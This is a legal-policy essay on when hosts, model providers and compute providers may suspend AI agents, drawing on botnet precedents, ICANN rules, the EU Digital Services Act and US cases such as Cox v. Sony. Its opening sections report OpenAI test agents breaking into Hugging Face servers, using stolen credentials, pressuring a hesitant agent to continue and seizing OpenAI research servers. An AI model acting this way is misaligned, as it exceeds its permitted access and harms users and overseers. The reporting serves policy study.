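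OpenAI also changed its view of the incident, which it first understood mainly as a security problem, according to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page it updated into September. It now thinks the intrusion happened because the models, to solve hard tasks, used methods the company did not want. If that is right, stronger barriers around the test would have contained the agents, but the same models could still misbehave elsewhere.

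### Why defence can come before attribution

Hugging Face could delete hostile programs from its own servers without knowing about OpenAI's involvement. The programs were unauthorized whoever had sent them, so identifying the process was enough. Hugging Face would also have borne most of the harm from a mistake, such as an afternoon wasted rebuilding a clean server.

Suspending a named customer takes away that person's access, so the host needs a reason that applies to that person. At a minimum, it has to know that the account is the source of the danger. Contracts such as AWS's require little more, but a host that looks no further than the account will often punish a victim. If Hugging Face had closed the accounts of the 14 users whose credentials the agents found, those users would have lost their work, and the agents could have looked for other credentials.

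As with the API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, cancelling the credential is usually the better first step, and the rightful owner can get a new one in minutes. Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials and recommended that all its users change theirs, which inconvenienced many people, but nobody lost an account. A provider needs evidence about who deployed the agent before imposing a longer suspension, and it should normally not impose a permanent ban until it knows whether that person was at fault or had been hacked.

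A host may defend itself only within its own systems. If Hugging Face had used the agents' storage account to delete their files, or broken into OpenAI's network to shut them down, it could itself have violated the hacking statute. This limit matters because an agent removed from a host's systems can keep running elsewhere. After 13 July, OpenAI's agents continued to operate inside OpenAI, and by 19 July they had full control of a group of its research servers. Only OpenAI could stop them at that point, but it did not know that it needed to.

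Hugging Face's investigation was also hampered by safety filters that could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. When the company tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face finished the work on its own machines with GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model. Providers can partly solve this problem by approving security teams in advance, as OpenAI has since done for Hugging Face.

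### Shared accounts, hijacked agents and groups

OpenAI had given many of its test agents the same login for an internal server, so a record of an action under that login could refer to any of them. Ordinary businesses create the same problem when they let several agents and employees share one password, as the wholesaler's staff and its stock-ordering agent may do on the marketplace. Giving each agent a separate login would avoid this with almost no extra effort.

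A hijacked agent's process and account can both be traced to the customer, but its instructions come from someone else, such as an outsider who hides a command in an email. The outsider may also be another agent, as OpenAI's agents showed. One of them paused after reasoning that it should not harm Hugging Face's real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission to continue. Suspending such an agent stops the immediate damage, but the sender can still recruit another.

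Suspension is also harder to justify when agents work as a group, because no single agent may have done enough to warrant it. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used the message board and divided up the work. One searched for credentials while others studied the scorer or passed on instructions. A provider that judged each agent separately could have seen many small, odd actions and missed the attack. Anthropic's investigators similarly had to combine requests from many accounts before they understood the spying campaign of 2025.

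Treating the whole group as one attacker would be too broad. About 500 of the 1,200 agents never joined the attack on Hugging Face, and a few refused on ethical grounds. If each agent had belonged to a different customer, a host that suspended every agent on the message board would have wrongly suspended about 40% of them.

Stopping only the coordinating agents might not have ended the Hugging Face attack. One coordinator, which called itself PHASEONE[big], sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. According to Redwood Research's (2026) web version of the joint report, the runs of all the main coordinators had ended by the morning of 12 July, and activity then dropped. But many ordinary agents' runs ended at about the same time, so the drop is weak evidence that removing the coordinators would have been enough. Agents with the same model and task can also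 take over from one another, and PHASEONE[big] had inherited its role from an earlier agent.

### Court orders against unnamed botnet operators

Courts have dealt with unknown operators before, in cases about botnets. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that carry out an operator's remote commands, usually without their owners' knowledge. The guilty operator is hard to find, and the owners, who are easy to find, are mostly innocent. Courts have therefore acted against the botnet's infrastructure without naming the operator.

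In February 2010 Microsoft sued 27 unnamed defendants in a federal court in Virginia over Waledac, a botnet that it estimated could send more than 1.5 billion spam emails a day. The hijacked computers received their commands through internet addresses ending in .com. The judge ordered VeriSign, which runs the .com registry, to disconnect 277 of these addresses. She heard only Microsoft's side, in secret, because the operators would have moved to new addresses if anyone had warned them. Microsoft then had to try to notify the owners, and the court later gave Microsoft lasting control of the addresses.

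The US Justice Department went further in April 2011 against Coreflood, a botnet that stole passwords and banking details. It sued 13 unnamed defendants in Connecticut and got permission to replace the botnet's control servers with its own. When an infected computer contacted the new server for instructions, the server sent a command to stop the malicious program. Within about ten days, the number of requests from American computers had fallen by roughly 90%. The program ran again whenever the computer restarted, so the server had to keep sending the command. The government removed the program only from computers whose owners had agreed in writing.

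Chris Palmer of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected at the time that nobody could be sure what the stop command would do on all those machines. The objection is stronger for agents, because a hijacked invoicing agent is also doing the wholesaler's real work, so stopping it could interrupt that work. Coreflood did nothing useful for the computer's owner, so stopping it was unlikely to interrupt anything the owner cared about.

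These cases show that a court can act without knowing who the operator is, but not that it can act quickly enough. Microsoft spent months preparing the Waledac case, while OpenAI's agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to administrator-level control across several groups of servers in under 13 hours, mostly on a Saturday night. Hugging Face could not have waited for a judge, though a court order would have been useful a few days later if the agents' owner had refused to stop them.

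A judge who hears only one side can also make a serious mistake. In June 2014 Microsoft persuaded a federal court in Nevada to give it control of addresses belonging to No-IP, a small company whose free service criminals were using to run malware. Microsoft meant to block only the criminals, but a technical error also cut off ordinary users, millions of them according to No-IP. Microsoft returned the addresses within days and acknowledged that No-IP had not knowingly been involved.

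### Conficker and the voluntary coalition

Conficker, a worm that began spreading in November 2008, infected millions of Windows computers. Every day it generated a list of 250 internet addresses and checked them for instructions. Its creators needed to register only one of these addresses to send instructions, so defenders had to block all 250 every day to stop them.

From early 2009, Microsoft, several security firms, internet registry operators and ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, did this together without a court order. Each acted under its own authority over its own part of the system. The malware's authors responded with a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day under about 110 domain endings, many of them national, such as .pl. The coalition then had to persuade registries around the world to help, and most did.

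It largely closed off this route, but the worm's creators sent at least one update directly from one infected computer to another, and millions of machines stayed infected for years. The worm's list also sometimes included addresses that real businesses already owned, including one that led to Southwest Airlines' website. Blocking the list without checking it would have taken those sites offline.

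The response to Conficker is an encouraging precedent for cooperation between providers, because the companies agreed on what to block before they knew who had written it. But none of them had a paying customer who wanted Conficker to keep running. When an agent belongs to a real business, a provider that suspends it risks losing the customer and being sued, so each provider is tempted to wait for another to act first.

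### ICANN's duty to act on evidence of abuse

Some of this cooperation is now compulsory for internet addresses. Since 5 April 2024, ICANN's contracts have required registrars, which sell addresses to the public, to act promptly when they have "actionable evidence" that an address is being used for malware, botnets, phishing, pharming (redirecting people to fake sites), or spam that spreads any of these. The registrar must take reasonable steps to stop or disrupt the abuse, considering its seriousness and the risk of collateral damage.

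The registrar doesn't need to know who is behind the abuse, but it must consider whether the owner of the address is a culprit or a victim. If a criminal registered the address to impersonate a bank, suspending it harms nobody else. If someone hacked a bakery's website and hid a phishing page there, suspension would take down the bakery's whole site, and telling the owner or the host is usually better. ICANN reported that its enforcement work in the first six months led to the suspension of more than 2,700 addresses.

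A similar duty would suit the hosts of agents fairly well. Evidence about the activity would trigger it, and the host could choose the mildest measure that worked. But ICANN can impose its duty because a company needs ICANN's accreditation to act as a registrar for endings such as .com, and no organisation has similar power over the firms that host agents.

The existing duty would also have been little help to Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents exchanged commands through public services, including a dataset on Hugging Face itself, so they did not depend on an address of their own. A botnet mostly sits idle once it loses its control server, but an agent with a goal can keep working without new orders as long as it can reach a model. The model provider can therefore stop the agent by cutting off its access, unless the agent runs on a downloaded model like GLM-5.2.

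### Identifiers and separate channels for agents

In a 2024 paper, *IDs for AI Systems*, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running AI system an identifier. Someone dealing with an agent could use the identifier to look up information such as its safety certifications and past incidents, and an investigator could find out whom to ask about the agent. Because each instance would have its own identifier, a complaint about the wholesaler's invoicing agent would not have to involve every other agent that uses the same model.

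*Infrastructure for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Chan and different colleagues, added two ideas relevant to suspension. Identity binding would link an agent to a person or company that is legally answerable for it. The link need not be public. A car's number plate, similarly, lets the police find the owner without revealing the owner's identity to other drivers. Agent channels would keep agents' traffic separate from people's, for instance through a separate entrance to a website. If an agent went wrong, the site could close that entrance without interrupting human customers.

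Both ideas work best for agents whose owners want to cooperate. OpenAI's agents were using other people's credentials and were unlikely to have labelled themselves as OpenAI's. A host could refuse all agents without identifiers, but an agent with a stolen human login would look like a human. Identifiers might still have helped indirectly. The name of an OpenAI server turned up in Hugging Face's investigation. If AI companies had published the names of their test servers with an emergency telephone number, Hugging Face might have been able to call OpenAI before publishing anything.

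The companies have adopted these ideas unevenly. Separate channels for agents have spread fastest because they are useful even when nothing goes wrong. Many online services now let agents connect through the Model Context Protocol, a common format that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. This is more reliable than having an agent click through pages designed for people. But few services require agents to use such a channel, and agents can still use the ordinary website.

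Methods of identifying agents have developed more slowly. ChatGPT Agent attaches a cryptographic signature to its web requests, which companies such as Cloudflare can check. Visa announced a similar system for shopping agents in October 2025. But most of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined at the end of 2025 had no documented practice of telling outsiders that they were AI. In early 2026, the US standards agency, NIST, was still asking for comments on how to adapt existing identity systems to agents.

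The signature on a ChatGPT Agent request also identifies only OpenAI, so a shop can't use it to identify the customer or distinguish one customer's agent from another's. A shop that receives a fraudulent order from one of these agents can block every ChatGPT Agent, or send OpenAI the details and ask it to find the customer. OpenAI can identify the customer from its own records, but it has no general duty to answer the shop within any particular time.

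## European takedown law applied to a hosted agent

In the EU, a shop that receives a false demand can at least make the agent's host respond. The *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires every host to accept complaints about illegal content, decide on them and tell the complainant the result. It also sets out when a host is not liable for what its customers store, and what the host must tell a customer whose service it cuts off.

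Most of the examples in the Act are posts, images and goods for sale. An agent that publishes such things fits the rules fairly well. Several articles are hard to apply to the invoicing agent, which sends private emails from a rented server.

### Duties of hosts and duties of online platforms

The Act classifies services by what they do technically. A mere conduit transmits a customer's information, while a host stores it at the customer's request. An online platform is a host that also spreads the information to the public, as a social network or a marketplace does. The recitals (explanatory paragraphs before the articles) in the Council of the European Union's text list cloud computing and web hosting as examples of hosting. Under these recitals, a cloud firm does not become an online platform just because a customer runs a public website on its servers.

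The wholesaler's host is therefore a host but not an online platform, so it escapes the last two rows of this table.

| Article | Content | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | No general duty to monitor | Every intermediary |
| 9 | Reporting back on official orders | Every intermediary |
| 14 | Published restrictions, applied proportionately | Every intermediary |
| 16 | A channel for notices, and a decision on each | Every host, whatever its size |
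| 17 | Reasons for restrictions | Every host |
| 18 | Reporting suspected crimes that threaten life or safety | Every host |
| 20 and 21 | Internal complaints and outside dispute settlement | Online platforms, except small firms |
| 23 | Suspension of repeat offenders | Online platforms, except small firms |

The email firm may have even lighter duties, because it transmits messages and the recitals list private communication services among the mere conduits. A mere conduit is exempt from liability whatever it knows, as long as it does not start the transmission, choose the recipient or change the contents. The email firm may therefore have the least reason of any supplier under the Act to act on a warning, even though it has the best evidence of the false demands.

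### What the host would have to disable

Under the Article 6 safe harbour, a host is not liable for information it stores for a customer if it has no actual knowledge of illegal activity or illegal content. Once it knows, it keeps the exemption only if it acts "expeditiously" to remove the content or disable access to it. In a claim for damages, it also can't plead ignorance if it was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent. General awareness that some customers run fraudulent agents does not remove the exemption.

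Article 6 does not itself require a host to remove anything. A host that ignores a valid warning loses its exemption, but the injured shop must still prove that the host is liable under national law.

A host can lose its protection if it knows of illegal *activity*, but the article mentions removing only illegal *content*. This makes little difference for a counterfeit handbag on a marketplace, because removing the listing stops the sale. But the wholesaler's false demands are already in other people's inboxes, on other companies' servers. The host may have copies in the agent's outbox, but deleting those would help nobody and destroy evidence.

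The host could delete the agent's unsent demands. That fits the wording of the takedown law best, though the agent will soon write more. The corrupt ledger is also on the server, but a wrong entry is not usually illegal, and the host has no way to spot one.

The agent's program and its saved instructions probably count as information. The Act does not define "information", but it says that the form of illegal content is irrelevant, and the customer uploaded the program for the host to store. It is harder to say whether the program is illegal. The definition of illegal content covers information that breaks the law "in itself or in relation to an activity", so a defrauded shop could argue that the program is illegal because of what it does. The wholesaler would reply that the same program sends hundreds of true invoices, and that, under the recitals, a host's response to a notice should be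 strictly targeted at specific items.

The shop has the better argument if someone built the agent to defraud people, because the agent then resembles a kit for making phishing pages. If the wholesaler is honest and the ledger is corrupted, the agent is an ordinary business tool with bad data, and calling it illegal content stretches the definition considerably.

Article 6 may not cover the shop's claim, because it protects a host from liability for the information it stores, and the shop's loss comes from what the agent did. If a court read the exemption that narrowly, ordinary national negligence law would decide whether the host should have stopped the agent. A cautious host will pause the agent under either reading. Pausing costs it little, because its contract limits what a wrongly suspended customer can recover.

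*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* cites Fraser and Suzor's argument that the law can coherently hold a firm accountable only if the firm has both knowledge and control. Article 6 fits this argument in the case of a stored image, because the host can look at the image and delete it. The invoicing agent's host controls the server, but only the shops know that they ordered nothing.

### Monitoring and official orders

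Article 8 prevents governments from giving hosts a general duty to monitor what they store or to look for illegal activity. An EU country could not require the host to check every agent on its servers in case one was sending false invoices.

The host may still investigate voluntarily, and Article 7 ensures that it doesn't lose its exemption merely for doing so in good faith and with care. But whatever it finds counts as knowledge, so a host that opens the wholesaler's outbox and sees an obvious fraud has to act on it. A host that never looked is still protected, which gives hosts some incentive not to look, in addition to the privacy reasons Microsoft gave for leaving its customer's files alone.

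An authority may also order monitoring in a specific case. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a national court could order Facebook to remove posts equivalent to one that court had found defamatory, provided Facebook did not have to assess each post independently. An order to block further copies of one false invoice would probably meet that condition, but an order to block all of the wholesaler's false invoices probably would not, because the host would have to compare each one with sales records it cannot verify.

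Article 9 covers orders against specific items of illegal content. The issuing body can be a court or an administrative authority, and under the recitals it may be a police force. Its power to issue the order must come from other EU law or from national law, not from the Act. Article 9 requires the order to include its legal basis, the reasons the content is illegal, the location of the content, and how the host and the customer can challenge the order. The host must report what it did, and must normally tell the customer about the order no later than when it complies.

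An order to stop an agent may not count as an order against a specific item of content. Article 6 separately allows national law to let a court or an administrative authority make a host end or prevent an infringement, and an official could rely on such a power. But the safeguards in Article 9 might not apply, since they concern items of content. The customer could then have fewer safeguards against an order to stop the agent than against a less drastic order about a specific item, unless national law supplied them.

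EU consumer law contains one broader power. Under a 2017 regulation on cooperation between consumer authorities, an authority can have a host disable a trader's whole website or app if nothing else would work and consumers collectively risk serious harm. This would not help the wholesaler's customers, because they are shops, not consumers.

### A valid notice about an agent

A shop that wants the host to act can send a notice under Article 16. The notice should explain why the information is illegal, give the shop's name and email address, and confirm that the shop believes the notice is accurate. It should also give the exact electronic location of the information, such as a web address, with further details where necessary.

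The last requirement is hard to meet because the agent's program has no public web address. The routing data in the shop's copy of the email may identify the email firm but probably not the host, so the shop would first have to find out which company runs the agent. A useful notice would then include the sender's address, the time of the message, the invoice number and a copy of the demand, so that the host or the wholesaler could find the right account. An identifier for each agent, as Chan and colleagues proposed, would work better.

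Article 16 refers to "specific items of information", so the shop can report Monday's demand but not one the agent might write on Tuesday. The host can infer that the agent may write another, but the notice gives it legal knowledge only of the item reported.

The notice has that effect only if a careful host could see the illegality without a detailed legal examination. One shop's statement that it ordered nothing would rarely be enough, since suppliers and customers often disagree about orders. Ten similar notices from unrelated shops in one afternoon would be much stronger evidence, but the host still couldn't tell from them whether the cause was fraud or a corrupt ledger, and an honest mistake may not be illegal.

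Whatever the host concludes, it must confirm receipt, decide in a timely and non-arbitrary way, and tell the shop what it decided. The Act sets no deadline in hours. Under the recitals, a host is expected to act without delay where there is a threat to life, and it should tell the complainant if it can't remove the specific item.

### Reasons for a suspension, and reports to the police

Article 17 requires a host to give a customer a clear and specific statement of reasons when it suspends the customer's account, or all or part of the service, because the customer's information is illegal or breaches the host's terms. The customer must have the statement by the time the suspension begins. The host must state the facts it relied on, whether it used automated tools, which law or contract term it applied, and how the customer can challenge the decision.

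The contracts described earlier promise much less than Article 17 requires. The unexplained notices that some Antigravity users received would also fall well short of the article wherever it applied.

Article 17 may not always apply. It covers restrictions that a host imposes because of the customer's *information*. Google could argue that it suspended those users for conduct, namely passing their logins to other software. A host could also argue that it suspended the wholesaler because its agent endangered other people, regardless of what was in the wholesaler's files. The article does not cover suspensions for unpaid bills, but the Act does not make clear whether it covers suspensions for an agent's behaviour. The article's purpose favours a broad reading, because a suspended customer needs to know the accusation whether it concerns information or conduct.

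A host also does not have to explain itself when it cuts off a sender of "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which might include thousands of fraudulent invoices. The recitals connect this exception with intentional manipulation of a service, for example through bots or fake accounts. A host should therefore still give an explanation to an honest wholesaler whose agent malfunctions, although an automated filter may not distinguish a malfunction from manipulation.

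Article 14 requires a host to publish any restrictions it places on customers' information and to apply them in a diligent, objective and proportionate way. If the host can block the agent's connection to the email firm, shutting down the wholesaler's whole server over 20 false invoices would be hard to defend as proportionate.

Under Article 18, a host that becomes aware of information suggesting an actual or likely crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities. If an agent were tampering with a hospital's ventilators, American law would allow a provider to tell the police, whereas EU law would require a host to do so. The host in the wholesaler's case has no such duty because false invoices do not threaten anyone's life or safety. Article 18 does not require a host to stop the agent, though it would be reckless to report the agent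 and leave it running.

### Appeals and repeat offenders on online platforms

Besides giving reasons, an online platform that suspends a customer over illegal or prohibited information must let the customer complain free of charge for at least six months under Article 20. The platform must reverse a mistaken decision without undue delay, and it can't let software alone decide the complaint. If the complaint fails, Article 21 lets the customer take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide. Its decision doesn't bind the platform, but a platform that loses pays the body's fees and the customer's reasonable expenses.

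The Act's outside review is an improvement on the four suspension clauses compared earlier, none of which provides for one, but the wholesaler can't use it against its host. A firm that loses one post on a social network therefore has a better appeal under the Act than a firm that loses the server its business runs on. A ninety-day review would be too slow for an invoicing agent even if the wholesaler could use it.

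Article 23 is the only one of these articles that requires suspension. An online platform must suspend, for a reasonable period and after a warning, anyone who frequently provides "manifestly illegal content". The platform must consider how many illegal items there were, what share of the total they made up, how serious they were and, if it can tell, what the customer intended.

These rules would work reasonably well for the agent mentioned earlier that writes its own posts to promote a company. A platform could remove the unlawful posts, warn the company and then suspend its account. But the warning may go to an inbox that only the agent reads, and the agent can publish hundreds more posts before a person sees the warning. The company's intentions are also a poor guide to the danger, because a well-meaning company can own an agent that keeps defaming competitors.

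It is less clear that the platform rules apply on the marketplace where the wholesaler's second agent ordered 900 pallets of printer paper. The marketplace is an online platform because it displays sellers' listings to the public. But if it froze the wholesaler's account over the order, the wholesaler could complain under Article 20 only if an unwanted order counts as information that breaches the marketplace's terms. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), which maps the laws that affect agents, summarises the Act as requiring transparency and accountability in content moderation, and a purchase is not content in any ordinary sense.

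### Whether model and compute providers are hosts

A model provider receives the wholesaler's data but writes the invoice itself. The safe harbour does not protect information that comes from the provider instead of the customer. The provider could reply that it only rephrased the ledger, but it can't easily claim to be a mere conduit, since a conduit must not alter what it transmits. If its service is not an intermediary service, the Act gives it no exemption but also imposes no duty to handle notices or give reasons.

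Scholars disagree about how to classify ChatGPT. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that it is a host because it stores users' prompts and custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot that users set up for particular purposes. They class it as a hybrid of search engine and online platform, and argue that searchengines are hosts too because they store queries to personalise results. They acknowledge that scholars also disagree about search engines, which the Act does not assign to any of its basic categories.

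*Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) predicted that most generative AI products would stay outside the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, because they do not usually spread information to the public as platforms do. ChatGPT has since entered that tier as a search engine rather than a platform. The European Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing and reducing the risks that the service poses to society.

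The decision to designate ChatGPT under the DSA was based on a count of 159.1 million EU users, which covers only its search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, report that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and that the status of its chat function is still open. They think OpenAI may have to include chat in its risk assessment as a "related system". The same argument might apply to ChatGPT's agent.

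The designation gives little protection to a user whom OpenAI suspends, because Articles 20, 21 and 23 apply to online platforms and the Commission did not designate ChatGPT as one. If Lorente and Gardhouse are right about custom GPTs, someone who loses a publicly available custom GPT could have a right to complain under Article 20.

The argument about stored prompts is less convincing for the wholesaler, whose program calls the model directly. The provider may keep the prompts for a few weeks to check for abuse, but that storage serves the provider's purposes more than the customer's, and under a no-retention contract there may be almost none. Even if the provider hosts the prompts, it does not necessarily host the invoices its model writes.

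A compute provider is more likely to be a host. The recitals list cloud computing as a hosting service without distinguishing between storage and processing, but under them classification also depends on a service's technical functions, case by case. A firm that keeps the wholesaler's program on a rented disk is plainly storing it. A firm that supplies only processors, and holds data in memory just while a task runs, has a better argument that it stores nothing at the customer's request. It would also have trouble acting on a notice, because it can't tell the invoices apart.

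### One-hour orders for terrorist content

EU law already allows fast takedowns without a court order. Under *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021), a national authority can order a host to remove terrorist content within one hour. Tech Against Terrorism Europe's *EU Rules on Terrorist Content Online* explains that the authority may be a judicial, administrative or law enforcement body. A host that systematically misses the deadline can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

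A removal order must give reasons and the exact web address of the material. An authority that has never sent the host an order must explain the procedure at least 12 hours before sending one, except in an emergency. The host must keep the removed material for six months, a duty that is stated in the standard form, the European Union's *Removal Order* (2026). A similar duty to keep a stopped agent's logs would be valuable.

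Review comes afterwards. If the order came from another country, the host or the author has 48 hours to ask the authority in the host's own country to examine it, and that authority has 72 hours to decide. It can cancel an order that seriously or manifestly violates the regulation or fundamental rights. Either party can also go to court in the country that issued the order. An author who uses the full 48 hours could wait about five days for the first decision. That delay may be tolerable for a video, but it could badly hurt a small business that can't send invoices in the meantime. The author may also not know about the order, because the authority can forbid the host to disclose it for six weeks and then extend the ban for another six.

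If an agent posted terrorist propaganda on a social network, the authority could use this power to make the network remove each post, but not to make the agent's host shut down the program. The regulation excludes email, and also cloud infrastructure that serves a website rather than the person posting on it.

If an authority finds that a host is exposed to terrorist content, for example because the host has received two final removal orders within 12 months, it must also take measures to protect its service. The host chooses the measures, which could include suspending accounts that agents run. This duty is the closest the regulation comes to addressing future conduct.

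### The separate rules for business users

A 2019 regulation gives some extra protection to businesses that sell to consumers through online marketplaces. A marketplace must give a seller reasons for suspending it, and generally 30 days' notice before ending the whole service. These rules could protect a shop whose agent manages its listings, but they don't cover the wholesaler's dealings with a host, because the host does not connect the wholesaler with consumers.

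The regulation is still in force, but a pending package of changes to EU digital law would repeal it (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the package on 7 October 2026, according to BILL's automated legislation tracker, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. Under the proposal, some provisions that other laws refer to would survive until the end of 2032 at the latest. One of these laws is the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, which uses some of the regulation's definitions (Göhsl, 2026, *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*).

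### What the wholesaler's host must do, may do and must explain

Suppose ten shops send the host proper notices at noon. The host must acknowledge them and decide what to do, but it does not have to search its other customers' servers for similar agents. If the notices make the fraud obvious, it needs to act quickly to be sure of keeping its safe harbour. It would naturally delete any queued demands and pause the agent, even though the Act does not clearly classify the agent as illegal content.

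If the notices leave real doubt, the host may wait without losing the exemption. It may also pause the agent under its contract, if the pause is proportionate. A sensible middle course is to forward the complaints to the wholesaler, without the shops' names if possible, since the recitals encourage people to settle such disputes directly where they can.

The host must tell the shops what it decided. If it pauses the agent because of illegal or prohibited information, it must also tell the wholesaler why, including whether an automated alarm played a part. A host might avoid that duty by saying it acted on the agent's conduct alone, but relying on that distinction would be unwise before a court has accepted it. The wholesaler can use the reasons to find the fault or contest the pause. The Act does not oblige this host to hear an appeal, so if the host won't change its mind, the wholesaler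 has to go to court.

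## American liability law: when keeping a customer connected is a risk

Under EU law, a host that ignores a valid notice can lose its exemption from liability, while American law usually puts less pressure on hosts. Copyright used to be the main exception, because a provider that kept serving known infringers could owe enormous damages. In March 2026, the Supreme Court removed much of that risk.

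### Sony's case against Cox

Cox Communications sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony and other music companies hired the firm MarkMonitor to find people sharing songs illegally and trace them to IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices over about two years.

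Cox warned a subscriber after the second notice of infringement. If more notices arrived, it suspended the connection until the subscriber responded, and after further notices, until the subscriber phoned. After 13 notices, it could end the service permanently. Sony pointed out that Cox had permanently cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, while it disconnected hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement it knew about.

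The music companies argued that Cox had both contributory liability, for helping others to infringe, and vicarious liability, for profiting from infringement that it had the right and ability to supervise. A jury in Virginia agreed on both and awarded $1 billion for 10,017 works. In 2024 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, rejected vicarious liability because Cox had not profited directly from the infringement, and ordered the damages to be reconsidered. It upheld contributory liability, reasoning that it was enough to supply a service knowing that the customer would use it to infringe.

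The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 25 March 2026. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement, or that the service has no substantial lawful use. Cox had discouraged infringement, and people use the internet for many lawful things, so its failure to disconnect known infringers did not make it contributorily liable.

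### The pressure to disconnect after *Cox*

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule was far too generous to providers. She wrote that it would let a provider safely sell a connection to a customer who says his last provider cut him off for years of piracy. She would have asked whether Cox had aided and abetted the infringement. Aiding and abetting also requires intent, but a court can sometimes infer intent if a provider knew that harm was substantially certain. Cox would still have won under that test, because a notice identified only a connection, which a household, dormitory or hospital might share.

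Her test would be riskier for an agent's host, which can often trace a complaint to one account and one program. Suppose the wholesaler also runs a marketing agent that keeps copying photographs from a competitor's catalogue. The host may know which customer and which agent are responsible, but under the majority's rule that knowledge alone does not make it liable for contributory infringement.

Ochoa (2026) writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seems to have rejected the older test, under which a provider was liable if it knew of infringement and materially contributed to it. But the Court did not review vicarious liability, so a host that takes a share of the sales from pirated material could still be liable. The ruling also concerns only help given to another infringer, so if a model itself produces a copy of the photograph, the owner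 can sue the model provider for its own infringement.

Cox may still disconnect infringers, since its contract prohibits infringement. But it no longer risks a billion dollars in liability if it keeps a household connected when one person in it infringes.

### Aiding and abetting: *Twitter v. Taamneh*

The complaint against the invoicing agent is about fraud, so a defrauded shop would have to argue that the suppliers aided and abetted the fraud. The leading modern case on such claims against online services is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). On 1 January 2017, a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal statute that imposes liability on anyone who knowingly gives substantial assistance to an act of international terrorism. They alleged that the companies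 knew ISIS was using their services and did too little to remove it.

The Court unanimously rejected the claim. Aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and the companies had treated ISIS like their other users. The relatives had not identified any duty requiring communication services to cut off customers once they discover that those customers are using the service for illegal ends. The Court noted that legislatures have apparently created duties to remove content by statute when they wanted them. It left open whether a duty to cut off customers might exist in other situations.

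It also said that a provider might be liable if it supplies a routine service in an unusual way, or sells something so dangerous that selling it to a terrorist group amounts to helping with an attack. It cited a 1943 case in which a company had mailed far more morphine than normal to an illegal operation. By analogy, a host that helped the wholesaler's agent get round the email firm's block would face a greater risk of liability than one that only kept renting out the server.

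*Taamneh* gives the wholesaler's host less protection than it gave Twitter. The relatives who sued Twitter couldn't connect the attack with anything ISIS had done on the platforms, whereas the agent on the host's server produces the false demands. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Court rejected a similar claim against gun makers partly because Mexico had not identified specific illegal sales, but a shop with an invoice number can identify a specific demand. State courts decide for themselves what counts as aiding a fraud under state law, though many look for the same combination of knowledge and substantial help.

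### The copyright safe harbour and repeat infringers

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 gives providers a safe harbour in section 512 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*. A host does not owe damages for infringing material that a customer stores if the host doesn't know about the infringement, doesn't profit directly from infringement it can control, and removes the material expeditiously when it finds out or receives a valid notice. A valid notice must identify the copyrighted work and the infringing material, with enough information for the host to find the material.

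The customer can reply, under penalty of perjury, that the removal was a mistake. To keep its protection against a claim by the customer, the host must restore the material 10 to 14 business days after the reply, unless the complainant has gone to court. A customer whose photograph is removed therefore has a clearer way to get it back than most suspended customers have to recover their accounts.

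A provider qualifies for the safe harbour only if it has a policy of terminating repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances", tells its customers about the policy and reasonably implements it. This is a condition of the safe harbour, not a separate duty. *Cox* makes the safe harbour less valuable, and Cox's lawyer conceded that it would do nothing for internet access providers under the rule the majority adopted. The statute does not define how many infringements make someone a repeat infringer. The reply procedure covers removed material but not terminated accounts.

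The policy applies to customers, so it is a crude way to deal with agents. If the wholesaler runs five agents and only the marketing agent copies photographs, terminating the wholesaler's account stops all five. The host could suspend only that agent, but the statute does not make clear whether that would satisfy the condition.

Section 512 also lets a court order a host to terminate a named infringer's account, after the host has received notice and a chance to appear. A copyright owner can ask a court clerk for a subpoena that makes the host identify the customer, without first filing a lawsuit, but the defrauded shops have no equivalent procedure.

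### Forty-eight hours to remove an image

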